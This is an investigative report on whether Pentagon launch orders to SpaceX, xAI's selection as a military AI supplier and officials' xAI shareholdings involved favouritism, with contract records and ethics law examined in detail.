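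The Pentagon's dependence on SpaceX would be a problem even if the company won every contract fairly, because a customer with no alternative has little power in a dispute. The Pentagon has taken some steps to develop other suppliers, such as signing a conditional commitment in November 2026 to lend Rocket Lab $150 million. Dave Cavossa, who heads an industry group for commercial space companies, attributed SpaceX's position to a "massive lead" that new companies will have to work very hard to close.

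Republicans have been more willing to criticise this dependence than to criticise the Starbase event, and a dispute over Ukraine prompted them to speak out. In October 2026 Ukrainian officials reported restrictions on their military's satellite service from SpaceX. Reuters traced the order to restrict service to the White House, while The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had given it. Musk and the administration denied responsibility.

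*Elon Musk's influence over military operations faces renewed Republican scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) reported what three House Republicans said about the satellite dispute on television on 6 December. Brian Fitzpatrick said it was a problem if a private citizen had so much authority over war and peace, and wanted Congress to question Musk and Hegseth together. Mike Turner said nobody but the president should have "a switch", and expected a vigorous debate about whether the Pentagon needs its own satellite system. Michael McCaul said lawmakers still did not know who was responsible. The dispute was not about Grok or the January speech, but it was a concrete example of the worry about a single supplier.

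#### The Warren and Schmitt bill

Members of both parties were worried about dependence on AI suppliers well before the Starbase launch. Warren and Eric Schmitt, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act on 15 May 2025, two months before xAI won its contract. They had introduced a similar bill in December 2024. Republican Pat Fallon and Democrats Sara Jacobs and Chris Deluzio sponsored it in the House. Schmitt warned against "allowing a select group of companies to dominate the awards process", according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers introduce bipartisan bill to promote competition in DOD cloud and AI* (2025).

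The U.S. Senate's *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025) would require a competitive award process each time the department buys cloud computing, data infrastructure or a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model such as Grok or Gemini). The government would keep exclusive rights to its data, and the department would have to lower barriers for small businesses and companies new to defense. From January 2027, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would send Congress a yearly report on competition in AI, with a public version.

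The bill would also bar companies with at least $50 million in Pentagon contracts in a recent year from using government data to improve their commercial products without permission. SpaceX would almost certainly meet that threshold now that it owns xAI. DefenseScoop described the threshold as part of the competition rule, but the bill's text applies it to the separate rule on data. Senior acquisition officials could grant exemptions for national security. The Senate sent the bill to its Armed Services Committee, on which both sponsors sit.

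The White House had similar concerns about AI purchasing. In April 2025 its budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". *Warren Questions Hegseth on DoD AI Contracting, Pushes for Competition* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) notes that the guidance exempted national security systems. It announced a letter in which Warren asked Hegseth to explain by 11 June how the Pentagon would avoid becoming locked in. Her examples of dominant suppliers at that point were Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, which shared $9 billion in cloud contracts.

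Hegseth and the bill's sponsors therefore both assume that a few dominant suppliers are bad for the military. The department can argue that adding xAI as a supplier of AI models served the sponsors' aim, although the sponsors would also want to know whether xAI had to compete for its place. Hegseth's complaint about consolidation now applies to SpaceX in the space launch market. The bill would not change that because it does not cover rockets or satellites.

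### Where the sides part

The department and its critics disagree on four questions:

1. Did the $739 million in launch orders have any connection with Hegseth's visit, or did the two simply fall in the same week?
2. Did xAI earn its place among the Pentagon's AI suppliers through the normal process, or did Musk's position help it?
3. Did officials who owned shares in xAI take part in decisions that could affect the company, and did the ethics rules allow it?
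4. Did the department hold Grok to the same safety and security standard as other companies' models?

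## Whether the $739 million launch award was connected to the visit

Hegseth spoke at Starbase three days after the Space Force announced $739 million in launch orders for SpaceX. The three new orders were placed under a contract that SpaceX had held since June 2024, and two of them were already a month old when the Space Force announced them. IBTimes UK wrote that the timing had "raised eyebrows" and incorrectly described the $739 million as a contract that SpaceX had just won.

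### How a company wins a launch order

The National Security Space Launch programme, now in its third phase, divides missions into two lanes. Lane 2 is for the most demanding missions, such as those with heavy payloads or unusual orbits. The Space Force planned in advance to give 28 of these 54 missions to SpaceX, 19 to United Launch Alliance (ULA) and seven to Blue Origin. Lane 1 is for missions that can tolerate more risk, mostly to low and medium orbits, and no company is guaranteed a set number of them. The January orders were all in Lane 1.

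Only companies on the Lane 1 contract can bid. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment and launches, chose SpaceX, ULA and Blue Origin from seven offers in June 2024, according to *FA881124DB003*, a copy of the federal contract record in the commercial database HigherGov. The contract is worth up to $5.6 billion, but the government guaranteed the three companies only $8 million in total. The command added Rocket Lab and Stoke Space in March 2025.

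A company's rocket must also have flown successfully at least once before the company can compete for orders. Space Systems Command stated this condition when it added Rocket Lab and Stoke Space to Lane 1. Rocket Lab had been flying its small Electron rocket for years, but it joined Lane 1 with a larger rocket that had not yet flown.

When a government agency has satellites to launch, Space Systems Command asks eligible companies for proposals, chooses one and places a fixed-price task order. For a later round of orders, the command's *Space Force Awards Task Orders to Launch Space Based Sensing* put the time from identifying the need to placing the order at two months, including a month for companies to write their proposals.

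The command is part of the Space Force, which reports to Air Force Secretary Troy Meink. Meink reports to Hegseth, so Hegseth has authority over the office that places the orders, though he is several levels above it.

### What the Space Force bought

The January announcement covered nine launches for two customers. The Space Development Agency (SDA) builds large groups of low-orbit satellites for missile warning, tracking and communications. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and operates the country's spy satellites.

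| Order | Launches and satellites | Projected launch dates | Start date of order | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDA-2 | Two launches for 18 missile-tracking satellites from L3Harris; one for eight fire-control satellites from Millennium Space Systems | From July–September 2026 | 8 December 2025 | Up to $254.8 million |
| SDA-3 | Two launches for 18 missile-tracking satellites from Lockheed Martin | From April–June 2027 | 8 December 2025 | Up to $163.0 million |
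| NTO-5 | Four launches for the NRO; satellites secret | October–December 2026 and January–March 2028 | 9 January 2026 | $324.9 million, or up to $642.7 million with options |

The five SDA launches carry 44 satellites in all. The eight from Millennium are meant to demonstrate whether satellites in low orbit can track a missile precisely enough to guide an interceptor to it. Erwin (2026), in *Space Force awards $739 million in launch orders to SpaceX*, gave 18 satellites for each tracking launch, but Space Systems Command said that each pair of launches would carry 18.

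The contract records total about $743 million, slightly more than the Space Force announced. That total excludes options on the NRO order, which could nearly double that order's value. Even so, the announced $739 million is only about 4 per cent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, and the launches continue into 2028.

The average price was $739 million divided by nine, or about $82 million a launch. The other Lane 1 orders that the Space Force has announced for SpaceX make a useful comparison:

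| Announced | Launches | Total | Average per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 9 | $733.5 million | About $82 million |
| June 2025 | 1 | $81 million | $81 million |
| January 2026 | 9 | $739 million | About $82 million |
| Spring 2026 (SDA-4) | 2 | $178.5 million | About $89 million |
| By July 2026 | 18 | $1.6 billion | About $89 million |

SpaceX therefore charged about the same in January 2026 as it had under the Biden administration, and more afterwards. The contract record for SDA-4 lists a lower maximum of $170.7 million, or about $85 million a launch, but that is still above the January average. The missions differ, so small gaps in price may mean little. A larger weakness is that every price compared is SpaceX's own, so the comparison can't show whether taxpayers got a good price. It does suggest that SpaceX got no special price in January.

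### The dates of the orders

In its announcement, Space Systems Command said only that it had awarded the launches "recently", but federal contract records give exact dates. HigherGov's *FA881124DB003-FA881126FB001* (2025) lists a start date of 8 December 2025 for the SDA-2 order, and *FA881124DB003-FA881126FB002* (2025) lists the same date for SDA-3. The NRO order began on 9 January 2026, the day of the announcement, according to HigherGov's *FA881124DB003-FA881126FB006* (2026). The orders for five of the nine launches, worth more than half of the money, therefore began five weeks before Hegseth's speech.

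The competitions began even earlier, since the reference numbers on all three requests for proposals belong to fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025. The Space Force was already planning this round in October 2024, when it announced that it would issue several more requests between April and June 2025 (SmallSat News, 2024).

SDA ordered the L3Harris and Lockheed Martin satellites in January 2024 and the Millennium satellites that April, according to Breaking Defense's *SpaceX to launch next SDA missile tracking satellites*. They would have needed rockets regardless of who was president or where Hegseth spoke. The department has not said when it chose Starbase, but the visit could have prompted the requests for proposals only if it was planned by September 2025, more than three months before the tour began.

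The date of the NRO order leaves more room for suspicion. The order began four days after Hegseth launched his tour and three days before he met Musk, so an official could have rushed it or timed the announcement to give SpaceX good news before the visit. A more mundane explanation is that the command completed the last of its three orders on 9 January and announced them all together. By then the request for proposals was months old and SpaceX had made the only bid, so a late intervention could have changed the date more easily than the winner.

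### A competition with one bidder

The contract records describe all three orders as the result of "full and open competition". They also show that each attracted one bid.

At least one other company could have bid against SpaceX. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Sweeps Another Round of Space Force's More Commercial-Like Launch Orders* reported that ULA and Blue Origin also qualified for Lane 1, while Erwin named ULA's Vulcan as the only other rocket certified for these missions. The accounts probably differ because Blue Origin's New Glenn had flown successfully twice but had not finished the certification that Lane 2 requires.

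The most likely reason none did is a shortage of rockets. ULA was still trying to fly Vulcan more often and had Lane 2 missions waiting for the rocket, while Blue Origin was two flights short of certification. Rocket Lab and Stoke Space hoped to fly their new rockets for the first time in 2026. SpaceX's Falcon 9 had already launched hundreds of times.

SpaceX had also won every earlier Lane 1 order. SpaceNews reported that the October 2024 orders covered seven launches for the SDA and two for the NRO, almost the same size and price as the January 2026 batch. Joe Biden was president at the time, and Musk was spending heavily to elect Trump. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Wins New Launches; USSF Continues to Press for Competition* explained that ULA and Blue Origin were still getting their new rockets certified.

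The Space Force announced SpaceX's next order, an $81 million launch, on 27 June 2025 (Machi, *SpaceX Secures Third NSSL Phase 3 Lane 1 Task Order*). Three weeks earlier, Trump had threatened to cut Musk's federal contracts. SpaceX kept winning Lane 1 orders while Musk was campaigning against the sitting president, while he was feuding with Trump, and after he and Trump had reconciled. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that political favour decided who won.

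The single bids do not rule out favouritism towards SpaceX, however. Officials can help a company without choosing it over a competitor, for example by setting a launch date that only its rocket can meet. No evidence has emerged that anyone did this with the January orders, but critics consider it possible because of the NRO's earlier dealings with SpaceX.

### Political influence over SpaceX's contracts

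Meink was the NRO's second-in-command before he became secretary of the Air Force. Citing seven people familiar with the contract, Reuters' *Trump Air Force nominee arranged satellite contract* reported in February 2025 that he had arranged a request for bids on a multibillion-dollar classified satellite contract in a way that favoured SpaceX. The NRO's inspector general investigated whether he had improperly steered the contract to SpaceX.

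Later that month, Warren and another Democratic senator, Tammy Duckworth, wrote to Meink about the allegations and reports that Musk had "pushed for" Meink's nomination, according to *Warren, Duckworth Raise Concerns Over Potential Quid Quo Pro* (2025), from Warren's office. If those reports are right, the official in charge of the Space Force owed his job partly to the owner of its main launch company. But the disputed contract was for satellites rather than launches, and no public evidence shows that Meink took part in the January orders.

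The president's family also has a financial link to SpaceX through Donald Trump Jr., a partner in the investment firm 1789 Capital, which has invested in the company. SpaceX has received $2.1 billion in government contracts under Trump since that investment, according to Washington Post reporting cited in a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). Officials might hesitate to decide against a company in which the president's son has an interest, even if nobody asks for a favour. This link is weak evidence about the January orders, because officials had no competing bidder to choose instead of SpaceX.

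#### The request for a Golden Dome review

Lawmakers had already asked for an investigation into Musk's influence on Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield for the United States. The Pentagon now expects the shield to cost about $185 billion. In April 2025 Reuters reported that SpaceX was a frontrunner for a crucial part of it. A source told Reuters that people in national security felt they had to be "sensitive and deferential to Elon Musk" because of his government role.

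On 1 May 2025, while Musk was still a special government employee, 42 Democratic lawmakers led by Warren and Representative Greg Casar asked the Pentagon's acting inspector general to review how the department was awarding the work. In their letter, published by Congressman Greg Casar's office (2025), they asked for an account of any formal or informal involvement by Musk or by DOGE or SpaceX employees, and whether the department was trying to win Musk's favour by choosing his company. If Musk was using his position to secure the contract, they wanted the inspector general to refer the case to the Justice Department for criminal investigation.

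The lawmakers also objected to a reported plan for the government to subscribe to SpaceX's part of the shield instead of owning it. They feared the Pentagon could lose control over the system's price and development, and that Musk could decide when the government had access.

No reply or report from the inspector general appears to be public. The request was about a different programme, so even a damning report would not have settled whether anyone interfered with Lane 1. But it might have shown how much influence Musk had over military purchasing in the months when the Space Force planned to issue its next requests for launch proposals.

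Warren and other lawmakers tried again on 4 August 2026, asking the new inspector general, Platte Moring, to identify all Pentagon awards since January 2025 to companies affiliated with the Trump family and to check whether officials had followed the rules in making them. They listed SpaceX among their concerns because 1789 Capital had invested in it, so the requested review could cover the January launch orders.

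The inspector general has been reluctant to examine SpaceX in at least one other case. In October 2026, nine senators asked for an investigation of the reported limits on the company's satellite service in Ukraine. The inspector general's office replied that the Air Force was better placed to answer them, according to EconoTimes' *Pentagon Watchdog Says Air Force Is Better Placed to Address Ukraine Inquiry* (2026). Raw Story's *Pentagon watchdog refuses to probe Musk's Starlink slowdown* (2026) noted that the senators came from both parties. Novelly reported that lawmakers could themselves look into how the military came to rely so heavily on SpaceX.

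In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that defense officials had dropped SpaceX from a Golden Dome group developing software to control missile interceptors in space. According to the report, relayed in *Pentagon Cuts SpaceX From Golden Dome Interceptor Group* (Faisal, 2026), SpaceX and several other companies had fallen short at the programme's first milestone. SpaceX is still competing to build interceptor hardware. The decision is evidence against blanket favouritism, at least in late 2026 and in a contest where the Pentagon had other companies to choose from.

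### One supplier of rockets, satellites and AI

Three weeks after the speech, SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, Gerut reported. The company that receives money for Pentagon launches now also pays for Grok's development and bears its losses.

SpaceX then sold shares to the public. SpaceX (2026) set a maximum price of $162 a share in a June prospectus for European investors, and the company has since listed on Nasdaq under the symbol SPCX. Musk kept control through a class of shares with ten votes each, and SpaceX told investors that he would be able to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval. Outside shareholders therefore cannot outvote him, even if they dislike a quarrel with the Pentagon.

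The Pentagon now buys rocket launches, satellite communications and AI models from one company controlled by Elon Musk. In February 2026, SpaceX and xAI jointly entered a secretive Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled software for swarms of autonomous drones, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). The six senators who wrote to Hegseth that month were also concerned about what military data SpaceX might see through Grok.

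The merger matters most if the Pentagon and the company have a dispute. The Pentagon can replace Grok fairly easily, because it has agreements with several other AI companies, but it cannot easily replace Falcon 9. If Grok failed a security test and the department wanted to remove it from its networks, officials might go easier on Grok to protect the department's relationship with the company that launches most of its satellites. Before the merger in February 2026, the dispute would have been with a young AI company that sold the military little else.

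This could happen without a threat from SpaceX, though Musk did make one in June 2025, when he said the company would retire its Dragon spacecraft but soon reversed himself.

The Pentagon also has some bargaining power, because SpaceX has a large federal business to lose. The Lane 1 contract lets the Space Force give future orders to any eligible company that bids, but this gives it little leverage until a competitor bids. SDA-4, the first Lane 1 order known to have followed Hegseth's visit, began on 31 March 2026 and again drew a single bid, according to HigherGov's *FA881124DB003-FA881126FB010* (2026).

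## How xAI came to be selected

xAI entered the Pentagon through four decisions over seven months, though news coverage often treats its entry as a single deal. When the department first hired xAI, it had several strong AI companies to choose from. That left more room for favouritism than there was in the January launch orders, for which only SpaceX bid.

| Decision | Type | Scope | Money | Decided by | Rivals |
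|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025: first AI contract | Prototype agreement | AI tools for combat, intelligence and office work | Ceiling of $200 million; sum committed to xAI not public | CDAO | Same ceiling and many of the same terms for Google, Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 22 December 2025: Grok to join GenAI.mil | Agreement; type not public | Unclassified work by three million staff | No figure published | The department; no official named | Gemini already there; ChatGPT arrived on the same day as Grok |
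| 12 January 2026: Starbase speech | Announcement, not a contract | Grok on GenAI.mil "later this month" | None | Hegseth | Thanks to Google, and a promise of more models |
| February 2026: Grok on classified systems | Agreement; text not public | "All lawful use" | No figure published | The department; signatory not public | OpenAI signed within days and Google later; terms may differ |

### The July 2025 contract

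CDAO (2025) announced the four awards together and said it had made them under its own purchasing authority. The companies were to build AI agent workflows for a range of military and office tasks. Doug Matty, then head of the office, presented the awards as a way to put commercial products to military use. The office did not say in the announcement who picked the four companies or how.

OpenAI had won its award a month earlier. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* reported that xAI was part of a second group with Google and Anthropic.

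Accounts differ on what kind of contracts these were. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) said that the four companies would compete for task orders, so xAI would have had to beat its rivals again before earning much. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* also described contracts under which the department pays as it orders. According to The Decoder, however, all four were prototype "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form of contract outside the standard procurement rules. OpenAI's award record in HigherGov supports this.

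That record is also the best source on funding. The department initially committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, or 1 per cent of the ceiling, and the total had not risen by the end of March 2026. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's agreement was due to end after about a year, an unusually short time for such a high ceiling. The department later extended it to June 2027.

No equivalent record for xAI appears to be public, so the widely cited "$200 million contract" refers only to the most xAI could receive. The missing record is not suspicious in itself. Other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on the government's main spending website, according to Jack Poulson, who writes about military technology contracts. He added that the administration had been phasing out anonymous access to the other main database.

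Much more is known about the terms, because The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that all four companies had agreed to build prototypes, advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, run simulated crises with officials and forecast the risks of future models. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions, threats and plans. The government blacked out large parts of the documents, including descriptions of work it later added to the contracts.

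These papers partly answer one of Warren's questions from September 2025, about how xAI's contract differed from the others. The public parts show that xAI had much the same terms as its rivals, but they do not show how it came to be one of the four companies selected.

### GenAI.mil and the Starbase announcement

According to the War Department, the December agreement would let military and civilian personnel use Grok for restricted but unclassified work, starting in early 2026. Users would also get "real-time global insights" from X, which xAI owned. The announcement gave no price and did not say whether the agreement fell under the July contract.

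When GenAI.mil launched, officials said that Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow Gemini. Signing xAI in December therefore carried out an existing plan. At Starbase three weeks later, Hegseth added a launch date for Grok and a lot of publicity, but no contract or money.

*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Grok did not go live on GenAI.mil until 31 August 2026, seven months late. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) had described both Grok and ChatGPT as available on unclassified military systems in February. If that was right, it must have referred to systems other than GenAI.mil.

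The delay weakens the claim that Musk's standing made it easier for Grok to be adopted. Hegseth had promised the launch in front of Musk and his employees, yet Grok became available no earlier than ChatGPT. The speech still gave xAI something its rivals lacked, because Hegseth announced Grok in person at SpaceX, another of Musk's companies.

### The classified agreement and the dispute with Anthropic

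A defense official confirmed to Axios on 23 February 2026 that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems. Until then, Anthropic's Claude had been the only model available on the systems the military uses for its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations. The Pentagon was threatening to cut Anthropic off and needed a possible replacement.

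Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in an essay that a powerful AI could study billions of conversations and "detect pockets of disloyalty forming", according to Fortune (2026). The department insisted on using the model for any lawful purpose, without limits added by a supplier. Emil Michael worried that the software might refuse a request during an operation and put troops at risk. He told a podcast that he had raised this with Hegseth after the January raid on Venezuela, when Anthropic asked the software company Palantir whether Claude had played a part. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026).

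Trump then ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries. In late August a federal district judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions were "illegal and baseless", Vincent reported.

xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" condition that Anthropic refused. This gave the department a reason to sign xAI quickly that had nothing to do with Musk's political position. Quality was probably not the main reason. Officials did not consider Grok as advanced or reliable as Claude, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*, and they admitted that replacing Claude with it would be hard. A weaker model can still be worth having as a backup if its supplier accepts the buyer's conditions.

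#### Whether rivals got the same terms

OpenAI reached its own classified agreement on about 27 February, four days after the news about xAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI said that it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. In March, Michael said he wanted to offer every supplier the "same exact terms" so that the department would have backups. He used to own shares in xAI, so his word is weaker evidence on whether the company got special treatment.

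xAI's terms may not be identical to OpenAI's. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. xAI has announced no comparable limits. But officials had told Axios that OpenAI and Google would also have to accept "all lawful purposes", so the difference may be smaller than it sounds. If the terms do differ, the favour went from xAI to the department, which got more freedom from xAI than from OpenAI.

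OpenAI's amended contract provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff and has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on xAI or Google. That is weak evidence that their contracts lack one, because by September the government had not released either company's contract for classified networks.

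The Pentagon also seems to have wanted its suppliers' models to refuse fewer requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described a contract document that called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the final agreement left it out. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation within hours. Even if the wording appeared only in a draft, it suggests that the department wanted fewer refusals, and Musk had long marketed Grok as an "unfiltered" model.

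By 1 May, when the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks, xAI's early start had lost much of its value.

### What the deals were worth to xAI

xAI's other federal deal brought in almost nothing directly. On 25 September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) announced that any federal agency could use Grok for 42 cents. The price covers 18 months, until March 2027, and GSA (2025) called it the lowest price and longest term of any such AI deal so far. If a hundred agencies signed up, xAI would collect $42, and it had also promised engineers to help them.

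Rivals made similar offers. OpenAI had agreed in August to provide ChatGPT Enterprise for a year at $1 per agency, according to GSA (2025). The companies presumably hoped that staff would get used to their products and agencies would pay for more later. xAI's deal lets agencies upgrade to subscriptions with more features, higher usage limits and stronger security approvals.

The July 2025 contract was also small relative to xAI's finances. If the department committed about as much to xAI as it did to OpenAI, the money would have covered less than three hours of xAI and X's combined 2025 operating loss. Even the full $200 million, spread over two years, would have added about 3 per cent a year to their combined revenue.

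DigiTimes reported in May 2026 that uptake of Grok had also been weak across the US government and among companies and consumers.

Given these sums, the July contract was probably valuable less for its cash than for xAI's new status as a military supplier, which could lead to larger contracts and reassure other customers. An official who wanted to help Musk could have done so by letting xAI into the group, without paying it much.

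### Musk's meetings with Hegseth

The evidence of special treatment begins with Musk's access to Hegseth. Musk visited the Pentagon on 21 March 2025 at Hegseth's personal invitation, and the two talked privately for about an hour. Officials said the two men discussed innovation, efficiency and smarter production, and that the visit was unrelated to DOGE (Lopez, 2025, *Defense Secretary Hosts Elon Musk at Pentagon*).

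The second known meeting, on 21 May, is more important. *US Defense Secretary Hegseth meets Musk for second time at Pentagon*, a Reuters report in The Standard, quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that Hegseth had met Musk "and other members of the X AI team". Musk was a special government employee until the end of that month. xAI received its contract less than eight weeks after the meeting.

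The White House had said that Musk would step aside if his government work conflicted with his business interests, a promise about his decisions as an official. In this meeting he was with a team from a company that wanted business from the department, which Hegseth headed.

Parnell said the meeting reflected the department's commitment to talking with the heads of AI companies, and a defense secretary who wants more AI would naturally meet the people who build it. But Parnell did not name any other chief executive in the statement, and no account of what Hegseth and the xAI team discussed appears to be public. The meeting shows that xAI had access to Hegseth at the right time, but not that anyone asked for a contract or that Hegseth passed on a request to the CDAO.

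### The account of a late addition

According to an NBC News report from July 2025, the Pentagon had been working on the programme since the Biden administration and brought xAI in only at the last minute. The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk's xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access*, a later summary of that report, identifies one of the sources as Glenn Parham, a former AI technical lead at the CDAO. He said the office had not been in talks with X or xAI before he left in March 2025.

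Both The Deep Dive and Senator Elizabeth Warren's office attribute the best-known phrase, that the contract "came out of nowhere", to a former Pentagon contracting official. Neither names the official, and it is not clear whether it was Parham. Warren's office added that other companies had been under consideration for months. The office relied on press reports, so its account does not count as a second source.

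Parham was well placed to know which companies his office was talking to. He worked on the technical side of the office that made the awards, and a serious discussion with a new AI supplier would probably have involved people like him. But he might not have known about contacts above his level, such as Hegseth's meeting with Musk in March. He also left about four months before the awards, so he could not have seen from inside how the office assessed xAI or why it decided to include it.

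His account is therefore good evidence that xAI was added late, but it offers little evidence of why. Someone senior may have told the office to include Musk's company, or the office may have looked at the market again in the spring and found a new candidate.

The department does not appear to have explained the late addition. In August 2025, DefenseScoop asked the CDAO about the awards, and an official replied that the awards would let the department use the "technology and talent at these companies". The official did not address xAI specifically, and declined to comment further or to say directly whether the office had placed any orders.

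### Ordinary reasons to choose xAI

xAI may have come late because it was a late arrival in the market. Musk founded it only in 2023, and Grok 3, its first model to compete with the best from its rivals, came out in February 2025. A programme that began under Biden could reasonably have started without xAI and added it once the model was good enough. By the summer of 2025 xAI was one of a handful of American companies with a leading general-purpose model, and leaving it out might also have needed an explanation.

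Buyers look at a supplier's record as well as the quality of its model. xAI had sold little to the government before, so the people who told reporters that it lacked the usual reputation for such a contract had a point. But the department deliberately used a type of agreement meant for prototypes and for companies outside the traditional defense industry.

The complaint is that xAI should not have been in the group at all. Defenders of the award can also point to the equal $200 million ceilings, but these show only that xAI did not get a larger contract than its rivals. A company that got in through influence would have received the same ceiling as one that got in on merit.

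Reducing dependence on one supplier explains some of the decisions better than others. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) quoted Michael as saying it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agreed that having several models was useful, partly because staff could compare their answers. This is a strong argument for the February agreement, when Claude was the only model on classified systems, and for adding a second model to GenAI.mil. It is weaker for July 2025, when the department would still have had three suppliers without xAI. According to Michael, the leadership saw the danger of relying on Anthropic clearly only after the January raid.

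The feud between Trump and Musk in the summer of 2025 also complicates the suspicion. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the contract expanded Musk's federal business soon after Trump had threatened to cancel that business. But the feud broke out two weeks after Hegseth met the xAI team, so the decision to select xAI could have been made before then.

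### The records that would help

The case for special treatment in July 2025 rests on timing, access and one former insider's view of the period before he left. The department could do much to confirm or dispel it by releasing a few records:

- **First contact between xAI and the CDAO.** If the office's technical staff approached xAI before 21 May, Hegseth's meeting becomes much less important. If the first contact came through his office afterwards, the suspicion becomes much stronger.
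- **xAI's proposal and the office's assessment of it.** HigherGov lists OpenAI's award as competed, following a published call for proposals, but gives no number of bidders. Nothing public shows whether xAI answered the same call or how it scored against the others.
- **Notes and messages from the May meeting.** The most useful would be anything that Hegseth's staff sent to the CDAO in the following weeks. Hegseth's calendar would also show whether other AI companies had similar access.
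- **Musk's recusals.** Any written promise to stay out of AI purchasing, and any contact that he or DOGE staff had with the CDAO about it, would show whether he kept his two roles apart.
- **The classified agreement and the payments.** These would show whether xAI got the "same exact terms" as OpenAI and Google, and how much money it has actually received.

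## Officials' shares in xAI and what the ethics rules require

Federal ethics law lets officials own shares in a company that sells to the government, but limits what they may do about that company while they hold the shares. The dispute over xAI shares therefore depends on what the officials who owned them did in office. Emil Michael's case is the most serious because his staff built the platform that Grok was to join.

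### The criminal law on conflicts of interest

The main rule is section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. An official breaks it only if four things are true at once:

- The official takes part in a matter "personally and substantially". Closely supervising a subordinate who handles it counts, but merely being in charge of the office does not.
- The matter is a particular one, such as a contract or a rule aimed at an identifiable group of companies. Broad policy does not count.
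- The matter has a direct and predictable effect on the official's finances. The amount of money is irrelevant.
- The official knows about the financial interest.

The law treats the interests of an official's spouse, minor child, business partner or prospective employer as the official's own. Prosecutors do not have to show that the official was biased or that taxpayers lost money. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the official broke the law wilfully.

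An official with a conflict can recuse, which means staying out of the matter, or seek a written waiver. The person who appointed the official can grant a waiver in advance, after deciding that the interest is too small to affect the official's work. Standing exemptions also cover some interests, including publicly traded shares worth up to $15,000. That exemption did not cover xAI shares because the company was private.

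The remaining option is to sell. An official who sells shares that have risen a great deal normally owes capital gains tax at once, which discourages selling. A certificate of divestiture lets the official defer the tax by putting the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees the executive branch's ethics rules, issues a certificate only if the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with those rules. The official must have the certificate before selling and must stay out of matters affecting the company until the sale.

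Section 208 also applies to special government employees, which Musk was in early 2025. The main leniency is that those on advisory committees can get a waiver more easily.

### The rule on impartiality

A separate regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, covers the appearance of bias in matters involving people and organisations close to an official, such as relatives, business contacts and any employer of the past year. If a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the official's impartiality, the official should stay out of the matter unless the agency decides that the government's need for the official's participation outweighs the concern. This permission does not override section 208. Breaking the regulation can lead to discipline but is not a crime.

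Pentagon officials must also follow a stricter rule that Congress passed for them in 2021. It bars them from working on contracts and similar matters involving a former employer for two years instead of one.

### What Michael promised

Michael, a former Uber executive, had invested widely in technology companies before Trump nominated him. Warren (2025) wrote to him on 2 March 2025 about his relationships with technology companies that might seek Pentagon contracts. On 20 March he signed an ethics agreement promising to resign from about 30 companies and sell 33 investments (Office of Government Ethics, 2025).

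The 33 investments Michael had to sell included shares in Tesla, Musk's car company, and in four of the eight suppliers that later signed the May 2026 agreements on classified networks: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Another 19 of the investments were mostly venture capital funds.

The agreement does not mention xAI. Michael's duties therefore depended on how he held the shares:

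| How he held the xAI shares | What the agreement required |
|---|---|
| Through one of the funds he had to sell | Sell within 90 days of confirmation, and stay out of matters affecting xAI until then |
| Through M8 Enterprises or another company of his own | Stay out of matters affecting xAI for as long as he held them |
| In his own name | No specific instruction to sell, but a general promise to obey section 208 |

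In all three cases he could not take part in a decision on an xAI contract without a waiver or exemption. The omission of xAI is easier to understand because the company had no Pentagon contract in March 2025, and the ethics officials who reviewed his investments may not have expected it to get one. They were relaxed about some of his other AI holdings. For example, they let him keep a stake in Cerebras Systems, an AI chipmaker, because they thought he could recuse himself from matters affecting it and still do his job.

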